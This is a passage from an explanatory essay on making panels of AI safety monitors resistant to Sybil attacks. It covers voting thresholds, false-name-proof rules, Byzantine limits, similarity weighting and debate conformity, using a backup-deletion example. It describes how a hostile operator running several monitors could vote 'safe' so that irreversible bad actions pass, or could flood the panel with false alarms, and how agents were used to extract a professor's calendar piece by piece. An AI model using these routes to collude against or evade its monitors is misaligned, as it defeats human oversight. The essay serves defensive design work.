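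These efforts mainly address which agent is calling and what it may do. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidelines on authentication, authorisation, credentials and governance, and rated only the software-identity standards, WIMSE and SPIFFE, as ready for production. Their criteria did not include whether two agents have the same operator, which a panel of monitors needs to know.

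Reid and colleagues consider the technical components mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues credentials for agents. They compare the situation to web certificates before Let's Encrypt made them free and automatic. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has little reason to identify anyone else's, and self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central provider, so current decentralised systems make credentials expire quickly, which is inconvenient for long-running agents.

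Identification is further along in payments, because a card already belongs to an identified customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January, lets merchants and banks recognise when an agent has made a purchase for the cardholder.

*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every agent working across organisations sign its messages and prove on whose behalf it acts. Each agent would also keep a tamper-evident record of its conversations, and institutions could inspect these records and restrict agents that misbehave.

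In one of their experiments, an adversary had several students' agents each ask a professor's agent about a different weekday, then combined the answers to reconstruct the professor's calendar. The professor's agent disclosed free times and named events in every run. Each request looked reasonable by itself, and a signature would have confirmed only that it came from a student's agent. Monitors from nine verified firms could coordinate in the same way without their signatures revealing it. Chugh and colleagues leave open who should set the rules and decide on penalties.

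### Objections and replies

Identity checks can discourage operators who have good reasons to stay anonymous. A researcher whose monitor often criticises a powerful company's AI agents may fear retaliation. Requiring operators to publish behavioural data could also cause harm. Ramil and colleagues warn that rivals could use the data to work out a trading agent's strategy.

An operator can prove some facts about itself without giving its name. An issuer could check each operator once and provide a credential that generates a different pseudonym for each panel. The company using a panel would see if two of its monitors had the same pseudonym, but could not link them to a monitor on another company's panel. The operator would show that its pseudonym came from a valid credential with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. The issuer would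 still have seen the operator's documents, and its records could leak.

Deposits and paperwork also favour large operators. A $2 million deposit would exclude almost any independent researcher, so the panel might lose the monitors that don't depend on a major vendor. The company can limit this by matching its demands to the stakes. For sorting customer complaints, it might accept pseudonymous monitors without a deposit, while requiring contracts for decisions about backups.

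An issuer that can refuse or withdraw credentials can decide who votes, and a corrupt issuer can invent nine operators of its own. A public log of all credentials helps outsiders notice suspicious ones. Using several issuers reduces the power of each, but if five issuers do not compare records, one operator can obtain five valid credentials.

Operators may also lie about their sources. Bara points out that a system that gives independent evidence more weight rewards anyone who hides a shared source. The company can record which files it gives each monitor, but it can't see what an operator obtains elsewhere. A signed false declaration at least provides evidence for a legal claim. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can show who is liable but cannot make that person pay more than their deposit. Bara considers it an open problem to design a system in which nobody gains by misreporting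 sources.

### Proving that sources do not overlap

Some honest operators will refuse to list their sources because the sources are confidential. Bara gives the example of a journalist who wants to show that two reports came from different people without identifying either. Operators might solve this by committing to their source records cryptographically, so that they cannot change them later, and then proving that the records have nothing in common.

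Suppose Alder and Birch send the company a hash of every source they used. The company can look for matches without seeing the documents, but it can also hash any document it suspects they used and check whether the result is on either list.

*Private set intersection* is a family of cryptographic methods that avoids this. In one version, Alder and Birch each encrypt both lists with their own secret key. The order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so a source on both lists produces matching encrypted entries, and the firms can count the matches without revealing the other entries. Birch could still add guesses to its list to learn what Alder had used, which is one reason to make both firms commit to their lists beforehand.

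The proof covers only what the firms have listed. Adding a blank line to a log changes its hash, so two copies of the same log could pass as different sources unless the firms agree on how to identify documents. Either firm could also leave a source out. And if the lists cover only documents, Alder and Birch could truthfully prove that they share no documents while sending every case to the same model.

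## Choosing a voting rule when some voters may be copies

The company may have to decide on a deletion before it knows who runs every monitor. It can still limit what a hidden operator can do by choosing how many "unsafe" votes, or alarms, it takes to stop an action.

### Nine monitors, five of them hostile

Suppose one hostile operator runs five of the nine monitors. The other four are independent, and each catches 70% of bad actions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The operator wants a bad deletion to go through, so its five monitors always vote "safe".

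Under a simple majority it takes five alarms to stop an action. Only four monitors ever raise one, so the company catches nothing.

If the company has correctly grouped the five and counts them as one vote, there are five votes, and three alarms make a majority. At least three of the four independent monitors must then catch the bad action, which has a probability of

4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴ = 0.412 + 0.240 = 65.2%

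The company could instead stop any action that draws at least two alarms. It would then miss a bad action only if at most one of the four monitors caught it, which has a probability of 0.3⁴ + 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³, or 8.4%, so it would catch 91.6%. If a single alarm were enough, the company would miss only the 0.8% of bad actions that all four monitors miss, and catch 99.2%.

Lower thresholds also stop more good actions. All four monitors pass 81.5% of good actions (0.95⁴), so at least one flags the other 18.5%. At least two flag 1.4%, and at least three flag 0.05%.

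An operator may also want to stop good actions, for instance to make the company's AI agent useless. If the operator's five monitors count as one vote, the operator can still raise one alarm on any action. A majority rule then needs two more alarms to stop the action, and the honest monitors raise at least two by mistake on 1.4% of good actions. The two-alarm rule needs only one more, which the honest monitors raise by mistake on 18.5% of good actions. Under the single-alarm rule, the operator can stop any action alone.

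If the grouping fails and the five count separately, they can trigger every one of these rules by themselves.

| Rule | Hostile group counts as | Bad actions caught if the group votes "safe" | Good actions stopped if the group votes "safe" | Good actions stopped if the group votes "unsafe" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority (5 of 9) | Five votes | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Majority (3 of 5) | One vote | 65.2% | 0.05% | 1.4% |
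| Two alarms | One vote | 91.6% | 1.4% | 18.5% |
| Two alarms | Five votes | 91.6% | 1.4% | 100% |
| One alarm | One vote or five | 99.2% | 18.5% | 100% |

If grouping fails, the alarm rules still catch just as many bad actions, because extra "safe" votes can't cancel an alarm. The failure matters only when the group raises alarms. No other threshold on nine separate votes would fix this. The threshold would have to be four or less for the honest monitors to stop a bad action on their own, and six or more to prevent the five hostile monitors from stopping a good one. A threshold can do both only if hostile monitors cast fewer than half of the votes.

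Grouping can also mistakenly merge an honest monitor with the five hostile ones. If the group votes by majority, the honest monitor's alarms are not counted, and the two-alarm rule catches 78.4% of bad actions instead of 91.6%. The company can avoid this loss by counting one alarm from a group whenever any member raises one. A hostile group gains nothing from this change, since it could already raise one alarm at will.

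These catch rates assume that the four honest monitors err independently. If they all miss the same 10% of bad actions, but each still catches 70% overall, the single-alarm rule catches 90% rather than 99%, and the two-alarm rule catches 87% rather than 92%.

### When extra names are free

A voting rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by casting extra votes under other names. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies which rules have this property, treat all options alike, and never make a voter worse off for having voted. With two options, such a rule may ignore the votes some fixed share of the time and pick at random. Otherwise, it picks the option that every vote supports, or flips a fair coin if the votes are split.

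Suppose a supporter of "safe" casts a second "safe" vote under a false name. If the extra vote helped "safe", voters would have a reason to use false names. If it hurt "safe", an honest newcomer with the same opinion would do better not to vote. To avoid both problems, the rule must ignore the extra vote, so it can respond only to which opinions are present, not to how many people hold them. When both opinions are present, a rule that treats them alike has no basis for choosing between them and must flip a coin.

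A coin flip would therefore decide the original vote on the backups, seven "safe" to two "unsafe", as well as a vote of 100 to one. In the nine-monitor example with the hostile group voting "safe", the coin flip would stop about half of the bad actions.

Conitzer's definition covers a voter who casts different votes under different names. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) requires only that nobody gain by repeating the same vote, which is the easiest form of cheating. It proves that no rule without randomness can meet even this condition while also treating all options alike and never leaving anyone worse off for voting.

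The company can delete the backups tomorrow but can't restore them, so it has no reason to treat "safe" and "unsafe" alike. In *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences*, Fioravanti and Massó (2024) studied groups that choose which of several items to accept. They found that if every outcome is possible and no voter can gain by lying or voting more than once, the rule must accept each item either on a single vote or only on a unanimous vote. For a decision to stop an action, these are the single-alarm rule, which stops it if any monitor objects, and a rule that stops it only if every monitor objects.

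The single-alarm rule is false-name-proof because an operator with one name can already block every action, so a second name adds no power. However, this also means that one operator can keep blocking a company's good actions. The two-alarm rule is not false-name-proof, because an operator can block actions alone by adding a second name, but it is much better if the company can usually group names correctly.

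### When extra names cost something

Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let each voter cast one vote for free and charged for every additional one. They expressed this cost, *c*, as a fraction of what the voter gains if their side wins. If option A has *x* votes and option B has a smaller number *y*, but at least one, the best rule that treats both options alike picks A with probability

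min(1, ½ + *c*(*x* − *y*))

Each extra vote costs *c* and raises an option's chance of winning by at most *c*, so it is never worth more than it costs. An option that receives every vote still always wins.

If an extra identity costs $1,000 and the loss of the backups is worth $1 million to the attacker, *c* is 0.001. Seven "safe" votes against two would then give "safe" a 50.5% chance of winning. For "safe" to win with certainty with the same votes, each extra identity would have to cost at least $100,000.

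As the number of voters grows, close results become rare, and the probability that the rule picks the true majority's choice approaches 1.

However, people who want the same outcome can share the cost of false names. If *k* supporters split the cost of one extra vote, each pays only *c*/*k*, so a rule that resists such groups must respond even less to each vote. With identities at $100,000 each, a seven-to-two result would give "safe" a 64.5% chance of winning instead of certainty. Large electorates no longer solve the problem. Wagman and Conitzer give an example with *c* = 0.1 and between one third and two thirds of voters favouring A, in which the rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time.

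### Favouring the status quo

*Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2019) avoids coin flips by making the status quo the default. A proposal to change it needs more than ½ + σ/2 of all votes, where σ is the share cast by Sybils. Even if every Sybil supports the proposal, support from half the genuine voters brings it only to σ + (1 − σ)/2, or ½ + σ/2, so it can pass only if a majority of the genuine voters support it.

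For the nine monitors, the status quo is to keep the backups. Because five of the nine votes are hostile, a deletion needs more than 7/9 of the votes, or at least eight. Two alarms are therefore enough to stop it, so the formula gives the same result as the two-alarm rule.

The formula keeps Sybils from forcing a change, but they can still block one. Genuine voters can overcome a block only if Sybils have less than a third of the votes, and here they have more than half. Correct grouping solves this by giving the hostile group only one vote in five. A deletion then needs more than 60% of the votes, which means four of the five. Two alarms still stop a deletion, but the four honest monitors can now approve one without the hostile group.

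The nine-vote example also shows why the limit is one third. Suppose three monitors are hostile and the result is six "safe" to three "unsafe". If the six are all the honest monitors, a rule that lets honest monitors overcome a hostile block must approve the deletion. If the six are three hostile monitors and three honest ones, the honest monitors are evenly split, so the rule must refuse. The count is the same in both cases, so the rule can't meet both requirements.

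The limit is tighter when some genuine voters don't vote. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) proved that if these non-voters make up a share μ of all voters, a rule can prevent both forced changes and permanent blocks only when 3σ + 2μ < 1.

In the correctly grouped panel, σ is one fifth. If one honest monitor fails to answer, μ is also one fifth, the sum is exactly 1, and the guarantee no longer holds. With three votes for "safe" and one against, the company can't tell whether the lone objection is hostile or honest. If it is honest, the missing monitor might have objected too. The limit loosens to 3σ + μ < 1 in a large population where the absences are random, but they won't be random if an attacker can delay selected monitors. The company should decide before the vote how to count a missing answer. For an irreversible deletion,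 it should count as "unsafe".

### Byzantine agreement counts parties

A limit of one third also appears in *Byzantine agreement*, in which computers must agree on a value even though some of them are faulty or malicious. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a commander sending orders to lieutenants, where the commander or any of the lieutenants may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that must be the order the commander sent.

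Three generals can't guarantee that the loyal ones will agree on an order if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant reports hearing "retreat". Either the commander sent conflicting orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. Lamport and colleagues extended this result to larger armies by having each of the three generals simulate up to *m* others, and concluded that withstanding *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals. If the generals sign their messages, so that nobody can alter an order while passing it on, agreement is possible with any number of traitors.

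Nine participants can therefore tolerate two traitors without signatures. If the protocol treats the hostile operator's five names as separate participants, it must handle five traitors. If the company first groups the names correctly by operator, the protocol has five participants and one traitor, which is within the limit. Lamport and colleagues assumed that the receiver of a message knows who sent it, and a Sybil attack undermines that assumption.

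Monitors need a protocol for agreeing on the result if they count votes among themselves, as on a blockchain, but not if a company collects all the verdicts itself. The protocol only ensures that honest monitors reach the same result. Signatures stop a hostile monitor from misreporting another monitor's vote, but five hostile votes would still outnumber four honest ones.

### Giving similar reports less weight

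All these rules work better if the company groups similar monitors first, but grouping requires a cutoff for how similar two monitors must be. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes a *clone-robust* weighting that doesn't need a cutoff. It was designed for news feeds in which somebody posts many variations of one message.

The method requires a measure of distance between messages. For a given cutoff, it links every pair of messages closer than that distance. Messages with exactly the same links form a class. Each class gets an equal share of the total weight, which its members divide equally. The method repeats this for every cutoff from zero to a chosen maximum and averages the results.

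Suppose the five hostile monitors' reports are all 0.1 apart, every other pair of reports is at least 0.9 apart, and the maximum cutoff is 0.5. For cutoffs below 0.1, which make up a fifth of the range, there are nine classes and the hostile monitors hold 5/9 of the weight. For the remaining cutoffs, there are five classes and they hold 1/5. Averaged over all the cutoffs, their share is 27%, compared with 56% if every vote counts equally. With 100 copies instead of five, their share would be 35%, and no number of copies could raise it above 36%.

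This limit holds only while the copies stay similar. An operator who makes the five reports at least 0.5 apart regains the full 56%.

Honest monitors that agree also lose weight. If the four honest monitors spot the same flaw and describe it in similar words, so that their reports are also 0.1 apart, most cutoffs produce only two classes. The hostile share then rises from 27% to 51%, enough to win a weighted vote. Berriaud and colleagues saw the same side effect in a small simulation with 26 posts, including six similar ones from independent users. An attacker who added 20 variants of one post got close to half of an unweighted feed. Weighting cut the attacker's share to about that of a few independent posts, but it also reduced the share of the six genuine ones.

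The side effect is unavoidable if the only evidence is how similar the messages are. A company can reduce it by also using evidence about operators and sources to measure the distance between monitors. An advantage of the weighting is that it reduces the influence of two monitors that look somewhat alike without requiring the company to declare them copies.

### Secret votes and debates

A hostile group has more influence in a debate than in a secret vote. It can persuade honest monitors, and honest monitors may also give up a correct answer to join the majority when they see that they are outnumbered.

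*Who Convinced Whom* (2026) measured how quickly debate makes agents' errors alike. After twelve rounds, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes. When each agent instead reconsidered its answer alone for the same number of rounds, the three were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. Debate was only slightly more accurate than a majority vote on the agents' first answers. *Minority Sentinel* (2026), on when to overrule a majority, cites a similar finding by Choi and colleagues that debating and answering independently were about equally accurate once the researchers combined the answers in the same way.

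An agent may change its answer without changing its assessment. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents completed factual statements that required an intermediate step, such as working out which country the Sagrada Familia is in. Scripted participants then unanimously gave a wrong answer. In three of the four models, the internal state of agents that gave in still contained the intermediate fact behind their original answer. The final vote lost information that the first answers contained.

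A monitor can also change its answer for a good reason, because another monitor may have found something it missed. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) distinguishes such changes from conformity by measuring how agents respond to other agents' positions and to their reasoning. A company can apply this distinction by showing monitors each other's reasons but not the vote tally. Five hostile monitors would then need a convincing argument to sway an honest one, because it could no longer see that it was outnumbered.

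Defences against conformity have had some success. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) trained agents to choose whose answers to consider and how to respond to them. On school mathematics problems, agents with a correct minority answer switched to a wrong majority's answer 12.5% of the time, down from 43.3% in an ordinary debate, although accuracy rose only from 93.5% to 94.0%. On harder mathematics problems, the rate fell from 51.4% to 18.3%, and accuracy rose from 76.3% to 85.0%. Agents with wrong answers also became more likely to adopt a correct majority's answer, so the training didn't simply make agents less likely to change their answers. All the agents ran the same small model, Qwen3-8B.

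Suppose the four honest monitors debate with the hostile five and abandon correct alarms 43.3% of the time. The two-alarm rule would then catch 52% of bad actions, down from 92% in a secret vote. At 12.5%, the rate in the improved debate, it would catch 83%, which is still worse than not debating. The real figures could differ, because monitors may conform more or less when judging deletions than when solving mathematics problems.

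*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) combined several defences in a group of six agents that answered 1,317 questions over five rounds. The system gave less weight to unreliable agents, checked claims against outside evidence, limited which agents could influence each other, and isolated the worst ones. The share of claims that were false and unsupported fell from 11.8% to 7.2%, and accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.7%. False claims spread most easily in networks where a few agents had many connections. A company that lets its monitors talk should therefore avoid routing the discussion through one or two monitors, since a hostile operator might control them.

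The safest arrangement is to collect and count sealed verdicts before the monitors discuss the case. The discussion can still bring out new evidence, such as a log entry showing that a backup is the only copy. The company should let monitors add alarms after the discussion, but not withdraw them unless somebody has checked the reason.

### Acting on the vote, discounting it or asking a person

Reid and colleagues choose controls according to how far common rules bind the agents, and a company can choose its voting rule in the same way. If it runs all nine monitors itself, it can set the threshold from their measured accuracy and shared errors. If several organisations have agreed to common rules, the company can group their monitors by disclosed ownership. On public infrastructure without a central authority, it can't rely on grouping, and a vote alone should not authorise anything irreversible.

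In the original vote of seven "safe" votes to two alarms, the probability that the action is bad can depend heavily on how the monitors are grouped. With the error rates in this section, an alarm multiplies the odds that an action is bad by 0.7/0.05, or 14, while a "safe" vote divides them by 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2. Suppose one proposed deletion in 100 is bad. If all nine monitors are independent, the vote lowers the probability that this deletion is bad to 0.06%. If five of the "safe" votes come from copies of one honest model, the probability is 5.9%, and if those five are hostile, it is 16.5%.

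For a reversible action, such as moving the backups to cheaper storage, the company could reasonably go ahead in all three cases. For a permanent deletion, 0.06% may be acceptable and 5.9% probably isn't. When the right decision depends on how the company groups the votes, and it can't work out which grouping is correct in time, it should pass the case to a person.

People can review only a limited number of cases. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 deletions a day, ten of them bad, and the company has correctly grouped the hostile monitors, which always vote "safe". Under the two-alarm rule, a person reviews about 23 deletions a day, nine of them bad, and the panel misses almost one bad deletion a day. Under the single-alarm rule, the person reviews about 194 a day, one in twenty of them bad, and the panel misses one bad deletion about every twelve days. If the reviewer always decides correctly,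 the single-alarm rule is worth the extra work when a missed bad deletion costs more than about 226 times as much as a review.

A reviewer who sees nineteen false alarms for every real one may stop looking carefully, and a hostile group can make this worse by raising alarms on purpose. If the grouping has failed, the hostile group can send all 1,000 deletions to review under either alarm rule.

But false alarms expose the monitors that raise them, because somebody checks each one. An honest monitor in this example wrongly flags about five in 100 good actions, and has only about a one in ten million chance of flagging 20 or more. The company can soon stop a monitor that flags that many from triggering a review on its own. A false "safe" vote may be discovered only after the backups are gone, which is a good reason to prefer rules that err towards false alarms when an action is irreversible.

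The reviewer should examine the server log and the backups before reading the monitors' explanations, because five explanations from one operator could sway a person too.
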